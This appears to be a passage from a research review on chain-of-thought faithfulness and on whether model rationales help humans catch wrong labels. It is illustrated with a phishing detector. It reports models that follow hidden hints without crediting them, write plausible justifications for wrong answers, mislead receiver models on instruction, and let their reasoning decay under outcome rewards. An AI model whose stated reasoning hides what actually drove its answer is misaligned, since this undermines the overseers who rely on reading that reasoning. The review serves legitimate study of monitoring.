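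Young had no human labels to compare with. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, with their own reading of 100 cases. It agreed with them on 80, but only 36% of the acknowledgments it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These rates imply that the human readers saw 16 rationales that credited the hint, and that the judge found 5 of them and wrongly added 9 others. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the humans on 84 cases. GPT-4o agreed with them on 87, mostly because it made fewer false reports, but it still missed about 12 of the 16.

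### Is leaving out a hint a failure?

Even a perfect judge could only detect that a rationale omits the hint. Researchers disagree about whether this omission makes the rationale unfaithful.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a chain of thought alone is not enough to show how a model reached its answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps follow sound reasoning, the answer depends on those steps, and the text discloses all the relevant causes. Requiring sound reasoning is unusual, because it would make an accurate report of a bad inference unfaithful, whereas most of the tests described above would count it as faithful.

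Barez and colleagues cite the planted-hint experiments and a case where researchers had looked inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up a rough sum of numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues suspect that written explanations tend to leave out factors that affected the answer because a model computes along many paths at once, while a text presents one line of argument.

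Zaman and Srivastava accept this account of how models compute but conclude that leaving out the hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful. If any explanation in words has to compress the computation, one that omits the hint may only be incomplete. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues do not require the text to match the computation one-to-one, and they accept that an incomplete chain of thought can still give insight into a model's reasoning. They also distinguish a causal chain of thought, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one. Much of the evidence in the reply concerns causal influence, which they already consider valuable but insufficient.

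Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, and later two larger ones, with three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. When the small models followed a hint, at least 80% of their rationales did not credit it. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares, the answer changed in 58 of 95 cases on one set of science questions, so the written reasoning had often mattered. For Llama 3.3 70B with the metadata hint, the answer changed in 1 of 471 cases on one dataset and in none of 188 on another. The model evidently did not need its written reasons in those cases, as one would expect if it had copied the answer and justified it afterwards.

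They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. For Dana's email, they would take the reasons that the model wrote when it could see the head of security's note, and give it those reasons with the original email, without the note:

indirect effect = P(legitimate | email, reasons written with the note) − P(legitimate | email, reasons written without the note)

The direct effect comes from adding the note while keeping the reasons that the model wrote without it:

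direct effect = P(legitimate | email and note, reasons written without the note) − P(legitimate | email, reasons written without the note)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the reasons never mentioned the hint. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger.

This is good evidence that a rationale can influence the answer even when it omits a hint. Like the tests that edit the reasoning, however, it doesn't show why the model wrote those reasons. "Incompleteness" may be a fair description of the omission, but it doesn't help a reader who needed to know about the hint.

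### Would the hint appear on another attempt?

If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to select among many influences, Zaman and Srivastava reason, then another attempt may include it. They generated 128 responses to each question. Let n be the number that gave the hinted answer, and c the number of those that credited the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the questions,

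where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. It estimates the probability that at least one of k responses credits the hint. Suppose that, with the note present, 40 of 128 runs call Dana's email legitimate and 4 of those 40 credit the note. Then faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is 88%.

With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B came close to 90% at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made little difference for most models. The main exception was Qwen 3 32B, whose scores rose with extra attempts for each of the three hints.

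A rising score proves little by itself, because the formula can never give a lower value for a larger k. The score can also be high when nine out of ten rationales omit the note, as the invented example shows. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if acknowledgments were due to luck, the scores should grow in a similar way for every hint, even if the starting rates differed.

Different starting rates are enough to explain the contrast, though. On the science questions in ARC-Easy, Gemma credited the professor in 246 of the 1,427 cases where it followed that hint, but credited the metadata in only 10 of the 2,282 cases where it followed that one. If attempts were independent at those rates, the chance of crediting the hint at least once in 16 attempts would be about 95% for the professor and 7% for the metadata, which is roughly the reported pattern.

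The judge's errors accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way. In the human check, 84 rationales had no acknowledgment, and the judge marked 9 of them as having one. If it made this error independently on each attempt, 16 attempts would produce at least one false report about 84% of the time. The flat scores for the other hints suggest that the judge makes this error less often on those, but its errors may account for some of the rise for the professor hint.

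The measure also does not explain why models credit a professor more readily than metadata. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, which is plausible but untested. They attribute much of the omission to tight length limits, but the experiment gave the models more attempts without allowing a longer answer in each. An analyst also normally sees only one rationale, so it helps little that the note might have appeared in one of fifteen others.

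### Detecting unfaithful reasoning in a single case

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether anyone can identify individual unfaithful rationales. Two experts labelled over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. Because nobody can observe the true reasoning, the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or arguments that seemed to work backwards from a fixed answer. They discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. Their final agreement (kappa) was between 0.81 and 0.97.

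High agreement shows that the experts applied the same criteria, but those criteria may still fail to identify what happened inside the models. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading applies fully here.

Shen and colleagues compared eleven methods, including random guessing, with these labels. They scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are really unfaithful) with recall:

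F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An LLM judge that read the whole chain of reasoning usually did best. Its F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 65 to 79 for the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but 42 to 71 for that of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. The gap may also reflect how often each model's reasoning was unfaithful, because F1 tends to fall when unfaithful cases are rarer, and random guessing generally scored lower on those two models as well. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning scored 67 for Llama on mathematics, but only 15 for GPT-4o-mini on biology.

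Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed a later release of the labels and separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen unfaithful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Scoring cases only by whether the answer was wrong gave 0.696, and none of the automated metrics did better. In that release, 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (69%) led to wrong answers, so a method that mostly detects wrong answers can appear to detect unfaithfulness.

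Comparing like with like gave these results:

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing steps, scored as intended | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Removing steps, score reversed | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Checking whether each step follows from the text before it | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.830 | 0.679 |

On wrong answers, no metric was distinguishable from chance, although the samples were small enough to hide a modest effect. In the first version of the paper, from July 2026, Angdembay and colleagues concluded that no signal they tested worked on wrong answers. They later added the LLM judge, which can still tell the cases apart to some extent, but much less well than on correct answers. This weakness matters because an analyst most needs a warning when the model has called a phishing email legitimate.

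The step-removal result is stranger. The test deletes one step at a time and treats a large change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness, but among right answers, the chains that the experts considered unfaithful scored higher, averaging 0.405 against 0.230 for the faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. A model that can solve the problem will recover the answer when a step is missing, while a model that built its reasons around a given answer may have only those reasons to rely on. On this account, the test measures how much the answer depends on the text, and a high score is no reason to trust the text. They also cite Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, who found that related tests did worse than chance on cases constructed so that the truth was known.

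The 69% figure is much less certain than the difference between right and wrong answers. The share is 52% (204 of 389) according to the counts in Shen and colleagues' paper, and the number of right answers with unfaithful reasoning fell from 185 to 107 between the two sets of labels. The experts could probably see whether an answer was correct, which may have influenced them. The judge's lead also calls for some caution, because the judge reads the same text as the experts did, and part of their agreement may reflect a shared idea of what bad reasoning looks like.

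Arcuschin and colleagues also could not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from an honest mistake in a single response. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks in which the reasoning omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Language models and human reviewers often did no better than chance on them. The tasks target cases where reading the reasoning fails, so they don't show how common such cases are.

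### What a single percentage can establish

Suppose a vendor advertises a phishing detector whose rationales are "80% faithful" on a planted-cue test. That figure applies only to that cue and the judge that scored the rationales. A low figure from a lenient judge would be more informative, because it would show that the rationales often omit an influence the researchers planted.

The percentage also doesn't show how often the model followed the cue. In Zaman and Srivastava's data for ARC-Easy, Gemma 3 4B credited the professor hint in 17% of the cases where it followed it, against 2% for Llama 3.2 3B. But Gemma followed the hint on 1,427 of 2,376 questions and Llama on only 161, so Gemma followed it without crediting it in 1,181 cases, compared with 158 for Llama. A company worried about hidden influences on its email filter might well prefer Llama, despite its worse percentage.

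Some of the counted cases may not involve the cue at all. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that Llama 3.1 8B first got wrong and then got right with a hint. On another run without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Their set-up allowed random variation, and the hints pointed to correct answers, so the problem is probably smaller in tests like Young's.

The percentage also doesn't measure whether the labels are right. In Shen and colleagues' original counts, the experts judged the reasoning faithful for 189 of 393 wrong answers and unfaithful for 185 of 790 right ones.

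The percentage is most useful for comparing two versions of the same detector on the same emails, with the same cue and the same judge. If it falls from 80% to 50% after an update, the engineers have good reason to investigate. They should also count the labels that the cue changed without being acknowledged, since that count can rise even when the percentage improves.

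## Do more accurate models write rationales that are easier to check?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that models that label more emails correctly do not give better reasons for their labels, although the answer depends on what the reader wants to check. Accurate models often write reasoning that another model can follow to the same answer. But this does not make their mistakes easier to spot, and in several experiments they were harder to spot than those of less accurate models.

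Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths problems and exam-style questions, where an answer key shows which answers are wrong. None of the three main studies tested a security classifier.

### Can a second model follow the reasoning?

Aggarwal and colleagues passed reasoning from one model, the sender, to another, the receiver, and recorded what the receiver answered. They used four senders and seven receivers, which makes 28 pairs. Neither model knew which model it was paired with, so a sender could not tailor its reasoning to a particular reader. The researchers calculated three rates:

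Verifiability = questions on which the receiver gives the sender's answer / all questions

Correctability = questions the receiver gets wrong alone but right with the reasoning / questions it gets wrong alone

Deceptiveness = questions the receiver gets right alone but wrong after reading corrupted reasoning / questions it gets right alone

For the last of these, the researchers told the senders to write misleading reasoning. "Agreement" is a clearer name for the first rate because it also counts shared wrong answers.

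These are the averages over the 28 pairs:

| Benchmark | Agreement | Correction | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 96.6% | 73.2% | 49.2% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 96.0% | 73.4% | 40.4% |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 81.9% | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 74.0% | 29.9% |

Receivers usually reached the sender's answer, especially in maths. The lowest average was 80.5%, far above the 20% that guessing among five options would give. Guessing is a weak baseline for the science and commonsense questions, because most receivers could answer most of them without help, and two models that both know the answer will agree whatever the reasoning is like. The maths result is stronger, because most receivers got most of the GSM8K questions wrong on their own, but Aggarwal and colleagues do not say whether they removed the sender's final answer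 from the reasoning. If they left it in, a receiver could have copied it without following the steps.

The table also shows that high agreement does not protect against deception. Deception rates were highest on the two maths benchmarks, where agreement was also highest. A receiver that readily follows a sender's reasoning can be led to a wrong answer when that reasoning is bad. The deception rates are probably underestimates, because DeepSeek-R1 often sent correct reasoning when asked to corrupt it. Phi-4-Reasoning, the other sender trained specially for reasoning, misled receivers the most on every benchmark.

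Larger receivers were not always harder to mislead. Phi-4 14B resisted best on all four benchmarks, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B, which is five times its size. Size also did not predict which receivers benefited from good reasoning. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B corrected 80.9% of its errors after reading a sender's reasoning, while Falcon 3 10B corrected 48.9%. Even the rate of agreement with the sender can depend heavily on the receiver. Mistral 7B matched the sender's answer on 97% of GSM8K questions but on only 33% of CommonsenseQA questions, where no other receiver fell below 77%. A company that tests its detector's rationales on one receiver would therefore learn how that detector and receiver work together, but not necessarily much about the rationales themselves.

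The benchmarks are older than the models, so some models may have seen the questions in training. To check, the researchers had another model write 250 new questions in the style of each benchmark. The pattern on these questions was much the same, with agreement between 83.1% and 98.9%.

The paper first appeared as *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, which claimed that verifiability did not correlate with accuracy. The current version claims only that standard tests of a model by itself do not show how its reasoning will affect another model. This is easier to defend, because four senders are too few to establish whether accuracy and agreement are correlated.

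### Does training for correct answers improve the reasoning?

Researchers with few models to compare can instead follow one model as its accuracy rises. Developers often train models with outcome rewards. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and it receives a reward if software finds that the answer matches the correct one, regardless of what the reasoning contains. Yu and colleagues trained small models this way on 40 kinds of puzzle and tracked two properties of the reasoning during training.

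Sufficiency of Reasoning, or SR, comes from giving the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, after deleting the stated answer. The second model must follow the steps exactly, without drawing on its own knowledge, and may report that it found no answer. Each response scores 1 or 0, and

SR = responses from which the second model recovers the first model's answer / all responses.

Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, measures how much the model's own answer depends on the text. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and have the model answer from what is left:

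CIR = average, over the cut points, of JS(P, Q)

Here P is the set of probabilities that the model gives the possible answers after the cut, and Q is the set it gives them with the full reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Suppose a model gives "phishing" a probability of 0.95 after writing its full rationale for Dana's email. If the probability was already 0.90 before it wrote anything, the divergence between the two is about 0.01, and the rationale has barely affected the label. If the probability started at 0.50, the divergence is about 0.21.

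SR and CIR can differ for the same rationale. If the word "verify" had already led the model to answer "phishing", its rationale about the link would have high sufficiency but low causal importance.

After training on outcome rewards, CIR had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks, meaning that the reasoning became less important to the answer, and SR had fallen on 17. Accuracy gains had no clear relation to gains in CIR (a rank correlation of 0.17, which could easily be chance), but they were correlated with gains in SR (0.57). The correlation with SR depended on tasks with very large accuracy gains. Among tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 percentage points, SR fell on 63%.

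Some of the reasoning that remained did not give a reader enough to work out the answer. By the end of its training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama 3.2 3B was writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions. On a geometry task, another model explained what the orthocentre of a triangle is at the start of training, but by the end it only said to use the formula for it.

Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these copies came within about 5 percentage points of the accuracy of the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, the gap was 18 points. This is good evidence that the low scores often meant the model had stopped using its reasoning. The model could do those tasks about as well without writing useful reasoning, so the reward did little to encourage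 it.

The results varied by task and model size. On the hardest level of a collection of competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% during training, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, larger accuracy gains went with larger gains in both measures, but for a 7-billion-parameter model neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. The experiments show that training for correct answers can leave the reasoning useless, but they don't measure how often this happens in the much larger models that companies sell.

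### Rewarding the reasoning directly

Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both scores. They chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had been close to zero, and asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write solutions as if for a student. They trained the small model to imitate these solutions, without the final answers, before training it with outcome rewards.

Without the examples, CIR ended at around 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. So in this case, reasoning and accuracy improved together once the model had seen a kind of reasoning that worked on these puzzles. For example, the trained model wrote out the intermediate results of each operation on a matrix, where it had previously restated the task.

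The other method needs no examples. It adds one of the two scores to the reward:

reward = correctness of the answer + α × SR, or

reward = correctness of the answer + β × CIR

With α or β set to 1, the scores rose and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. Rewarding either score generally raised the other, which is more informative than a rise in the rewarded score itself. That rise is unsurprising, particularly because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the SR reward and measured the result. The researchers worried that a model could earn the SR reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains persisted when they recalculated the scores after removing such repetitions.

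Part of the improvement may come from length, since longer reasoning tended to score higher on both measures. A more basic limit is that neither reward depends on whether the reasons are true. A detector that cited the invented macro in Dana's email could still earn full marks for correctness and sufficiency. A classifier's developer would need to add a reward term for whether the stated evidence is in the email.

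### Can a reader tell right answers from wrong ones?

A clear, persuasive argument for a wrong label would score well on the measures described so far. Zhu and colleagues ask whether readers should believe the label, which is what they would most like to know.

The measure v_bal (balanced error verifiability) is based on a rater who judges whether each answer is correct, first from the answer alone and then with the justification as well. The rater's overall accuracy on the second judgment would be misleading, because a rater who accepts everything from an accurate model will nearly always be right. To avoid this, v_bal divides the cases into four cells, by whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the rater first accepted or rejected it. Each cell's score is the share of its cases that the rater judges correctly after reading the justification, and v_bal is the plain average of the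 four scores.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 emails, where the detector is right 90% of the time:

| Detector's label | Rater's judgment before reading the rationale | Emails | Judged correctly after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 800 | 0.90 |
| Right | Rejected | 100 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 60 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 40 | 0.80 |

v_bal = (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.65

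This rater judges 830 of the 1,000 labels correctly. A colleague who accepts every label without reading anything is correct about 900 of them, which looks better. But the colleague scores 1 in both cells for right labels and 0 in both cells for wrong ones, so

v_bal = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

The colleague would get 0.5 regardless of the detector's accuracy, and so would someone who rejected every label. A score of 0.5 therefore means the rater's judgments do not distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

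Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five benchmarks, two of maths and three of factual questions. The raters were three small commercial models, which had to answer yes or no at once, with no room to work through the problem. For two of the seven models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the researchers could also test copies from successive stages of training. These are Tulu's results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last two columns average the cells for right and wrong answers:

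| Training stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Score on right answers | Score on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.7% | 0.691 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Imitating good answers | 30.6% | 0.755 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Preference optimisation | 45.1% | 0.779 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Final model | 48.8% | 0.782 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Accuracy tripled, while v_bal rose by about 0.09, mostly in the first step, and was nearly flat after that. With the justifications, raters became much better at recognising right answers but worse at recognising wrong ones, a change that the overall score does not show.

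The clearest drop came with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. Compared with the stage before, the average score fell on wrong answers and rose on right ones for both models, on all four benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues report for these stages. The raters were accepting more answers of both kinds. This roughly fits Agarwal and colleagues' argument about incentives, since people who choose between answers may reward a convincing justification whether or not the answer is right.

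Another possible explanation is that as a model improves, it gets the easier problems right, so its remaining errors are on harder problems, where any rater would struggle. This must account for some of the drop, but probably not all of it, because the final training stage usually raised accuracy a little further, yet the score on wrong answers partly recovered in seven of the eight comparisons.

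### More accurate models, less visible errors

The comparison between different models points the same way. These are the results on GSM8K and on the general-knowledge test MMLU:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K v_bal | MMLU accuracy | MMLU v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 56.3% | 0.654 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 62.4% | 0.629 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 62.8% | 0.648 |
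| Qwen3 8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 71.2% | 0.639 |
| Grok 4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 71.6% | 0.539 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 77.1% | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 83.3% | 0.563 |

Almost all of the difference comes from wrong answers. When raters had first accepted a wrong GSM8K answer, reading the justification led them to the correct judgment in 59.5% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 7.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 7.1% for Grok 4.

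The MMLU results deserve more weight than the maths ones. A model that gets 98% of MATH500 right has only about ten wrong answers, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key, so Qwen3's v_bal of 0.516 on that benchmark is based on very little evidence. The GSM8K scores also vary between experiments. For the same final Tulu model, Zhu and colleagues give 0.839 in the comparison of training stages, 0.788 in the comparison between models and 0.757 as the baseline for a rewriting experiment. A difference of a few hundredths between two models on GSM8K therefore means little, although the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 is much larger. On MMLU, every model made plenty of mistakes, and the three most accurate models still had the three lowest v_bal scores.

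The pattern has exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest v_bal of all seven models on MATH500, at 0.833, with an accuracy of 90.3%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen3 had the highest score and was also more accurate than the three models at the top of the table. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3 has 8 billion parameters, about as many as each of those three. The results support the conclusion that greater accuracy doesn't necessarily come with greater error verifiability. They don't show that accuracy causes the decline, because the models also differ in training and style and make their mistakes on different questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest presenting identical justifications as the work of different models, which would help separate the effect of the text from that of the model's ability.

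A smaller experiment avoids some of these problems by keeping the model the same. The researchers took five answers from one model and selected the one it rated most likely to be true. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, this raised accuracy by 4 percentage points and lowered v_bal by 0.05. For Tulu, it raised accuracy by nearly 9 points and left v_bal almost unchanged.

### What the students did

The raters in these experiments were language models that had to answer without reasoning first, so the results might be due more to the raters' haste than to the justifications. Zhu and colleagues therefore also recruited 19 university students, after a screening test in maths and reading. They picked 40 answers to MATH500 problems, ten from each of the four cells, and each student judged 16 of them, half with the justification and half without. The students could not use paper, a calculator or any other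 tool, and had at most four minutes for each judgment. Their pay depended partly on accuracy.

The students correctly judged 83.6% of the answers without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgments out of just over 140 in each condition, which is too small to be evidence that the justifications did harm. The result does suggest that they did not help much, at least for students who could solve many of the problems themselves.

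The models' results on the same 40 items make this easier to understand:

| What the rater could use | Students | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 83.6% | 55.0% |
| Answer only, with written reasoning first | not tested | 85.0% |
| Answer and justification | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| Answer and justification, with written reasoning first | not tested | 90.8% |

The models did badly with the answer alone partly because the researchers chose items that the models had often misjudged. Seeing the justification raised their accuracy by about 30 points, but working through the problem themselves without seeing it helped just as much. A justification may therefore be most useful to a reader who would not otherwise think about the question. The students were presumably thinking in both conditions, and so had less to gain from it.

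The study used 40 maths problems and 19 students, so it cannot settle how people in general use rationales. Experiments with other readers and other tasks are also relevant. Nor did the study test the case where a rationale might matter most, when the reader could not find the answer alone but could check a reason once someone pointed it out. An analyst who had not thought to look at the domain in Dana's email is in that position.

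### Changing the justification without changing the answer

If accurate models don't automatically write helpful justifications, rewriting the justifications afterwards might help. Zhu and colleagues tried this with three of the smaller models, keeping every answer the same.

Having a model rewrite the justifications as numbered steps, in more formal language, or in a shorter and simpler form did not help. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered v_bal for all three models, by as much as 0.08. On the other benchmarks, the effects were small or inconsistent.

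Expressing doubt did not work either. The researchers ranked each model's answers by confidence, measured in three ways, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. If low confidence had reliably identified wrong answers, hedging only those answers would have worked best. But in most settings, hedging every answer or none worked at least as well, and the improvement was typically below 0.02. The confidence measures were therefore a poor guide to which answers needed a warning.

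Two methods did help, and both gave the rewriting model information that was not in the original justification. In reflect-and-rephrase, the model compares the justification with several other responses to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to make the doubtful steps visible. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 for every model on both maths benchmarks, mostly by helping raters catch wrong answers. On factual questions it had no reliable effect, and for Tulu on TruthfulQA it lowered v_bal by 0.069. Zhu and colleagues think this is because a calculation can be checked from its own steps, while a factual claim can't. Comparing responses won't reveal a false belief that they all repeat.

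The method for factual questions was oracle-rephrase, in which a small model lists the separate claims in the justification and a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) judges whether each is correct. The small model then adds a visible note beside any claim that the stronger model judged false or could not verify. This raised v_bal for all three models on both factual benchmarks, by 0.026 to 0.086.

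For Dana's email, the result might look like this:

> The link opens the company's own payroll portal. (Note: the link opens northfield-pay-verify, which Northfield does not own.)

An analyst who reads this will probably reject the label "legitimate" because someone looked up the domain. The original rationale contributed only a claim specific enough to look up. The method also works less well than the example suggests. Of the wrong MMLU answers from Llama 3.1 8B that raters had first accepted, they recognized 29.3% as wrong after reading the justification and about 51% with the notes, so they still believed nearly half.

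If a company has a stronger model that can check every claim, it might prefer to let that model choose the label instead. The notes make more sense when the checker is cheap to run and limited, such as a program that can look up who owns a domain but cannot judge a whole email.

### From exam questions to labels

These measures can be applied to an ordinary classifier, such as a detector of AI-written text. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a short rationale and then label a text as human or AI. They had GPT-5 write example rationales and labels, and kept only those with the required format and the right label. They trained the small model on 19,684 of these examples, then on 77,103 texts that had labels but no rationales. It correctly labeled 95.3% of 9,600 test texts, half of which were written by people. Several much larger general-purpose models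 without this training were at least 20 percentage points less accurate.

Su and colleagues report that the detector's rationales are strongly aligned with its labels and contain interpretable evidence. Readers could easily mistake this result about sufficiency for one about correctness. An accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 451 texts with the wrong label. If a reader could recover the detector's label from 99% of its rationales, the other 1% would cover 96 texts. Even if all 96 were mislabeled, at least 355 of the 451 wrong labels would come with a rationale that clearly supported them. A student whose own essay was among those texts would be given a clear argument that a machine had written it.

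The same argument applies to any accurate classifier. If its rationales have nearly perfect sufficiency, most of its errors come with rationales that strongly support the wrong label. A developer can use such a score to confirm that rationales fit their labels, but a reader looking for wrong labels would be helped more by rationales that sometimes fit badly, as long as this happened mainly when the label was wrong.

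The training procedure is also a reason for caution, because checking that GPT-5 gave the right label does not check each reason it wrote. The researchers did, however, compare the quality of rationales when they chose GPT-5's instructions. The detector was more accurate when it reasoned before answering, which is some evidence that it uses its written reasons, but this does not show which of those reasons mattered.

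Agreement rates need more careful interpretation with two labels than with an open-ended maths problem. If a second model sees Dana's email along with the rationale, it may reach "phishing" without using the rationale. Suppose it agrees with the detector on 92% of emails without a rationale and on 96% with one. Reporting "96% verifiability" would credit the rationales with agreement that mostly existed without them. The experimenter should publish both figures, or show the second model only the rationale, with the label removed.

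The result on outcome rewards probably applies broadly to classification. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning declined on tasks that a model could do about as well without it. Many labelling tasks may be like that, since older classifiers assign labels without writing anything, but experiments on puzzles can't show whether a particular phishing detector has the problem. Its developers can find out by training one copy to label emails without writing reasons first. If that copy is just as accurate as the one that writes reasons, they should not assume that the reasons affect the labels.

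Security labels are more like the factual questions than the maths problems. The text of an email can't establish whether Northfield owns a domain, and five rationales from the same detector could all accept a false address. Zhu and colleagues' evidence suggests that checking each claim against an outside source would be more useful here than comparing several rationales. They did not test this on classification, and they say the challenges may be different in code, medicine and law.

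v_bal also doesn't quite suit a security team's needs, because it gives right and wrong labels equal weight but doesn't separate missed threats from false alarms. On the day when 1,000 emails reached Northfield, the detector missed 5 phishing emails and wrongly flagged 19 harmless ones. If an analyst's rationales had exposed all 19 false alarms but none of the missed attacks, they would have exposed 79% of the wrong labels. The team would need separate scores for the two kinds of error to notice that the 5 phishing emails had got through.

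## Does reasoning at greater length improve the label or the rationale?

The balance between missed attacks and false alarms also affects whether, and for how long, a detector should reason before it answers. Reasoning can affect the label and the rationale separately. It raises accuracy on some tasks and lowers it on others, and it tends to make a classifier miss more threats when a team can tolerate very few false alarms. A longer rationale usually mentions more of the factors that decided the label, but also more irrelevant ones.

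### Why small false positive rates matter

Most of the alerts that reach a security team are harmless. Say 100,000 alerts arrive and 100 of them are real attacks. Two invented detectors might do this:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 38% |

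The strict detector misses 40 attacks and the sensitive one misses 5. But a team with time for 200 investigations can check everything the strict detector flags and find all 60 attacks among those flags. If it instead checks 200 of the sensitive detector's 1,094 flags at random, it will find about 17.

Accuracy hides this difference. A detector that never flags anything is right about 99.9% of these alerts.

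### Reasoning on and off

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured how reasoning affects recall when the false positive rate has to stay low. In one task, safety classification, a model decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is unsafe. In the other, hallucination detection, it decides whether the supplied documents support an answer.

Each model did the tasks twice, once writing reasons before the label and once giving the label immediately. To get immediate labels from models that reason by default, the researchers started the output with an empty reasoning section. They then recorded the probability each model gave to the label "unsafe" or "hallucinated". A classifier normally flags everything above 0.5. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, so the researchers raised it until at most 1% of harmless items were flagged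 and measured recall at that threshold.

These are average results for three of the models. QwQ-32B is a general reasoning model, while the other two had special training for their task. AUROC again measures how well the scores separate bad items from harmless ones:

| Model and task | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
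| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, safety | On | 80.6% | 0.855 | 13.8% | 46.0% |
| | Off | 76.9% | 0.884 | 40.0% | 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | On | 80.6% | 0.858 | 8.1% | 40.2% |
| | Off | 80.4% | 0.872 | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Lynx 8B, hallucination | On | 83.0% | 0.876 | 35.4% | 60.5% |
| | Off | 71.9% | 0.843 | 46.5% | 59.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | On | 85.8% | 0.921 | 39.2% | 69.1% |
| | Off | 81.4% | 0.889 | 51.8% | 65.6% |

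Average recall was higher without reasoning in all 19 combinations of model and task at a false positive rate of 1%. On hallucination detection, this advantage had often disappeared by a false positive rate of 5%, so whether reasoning helps on that task depends on how many false alarms a company can accept.

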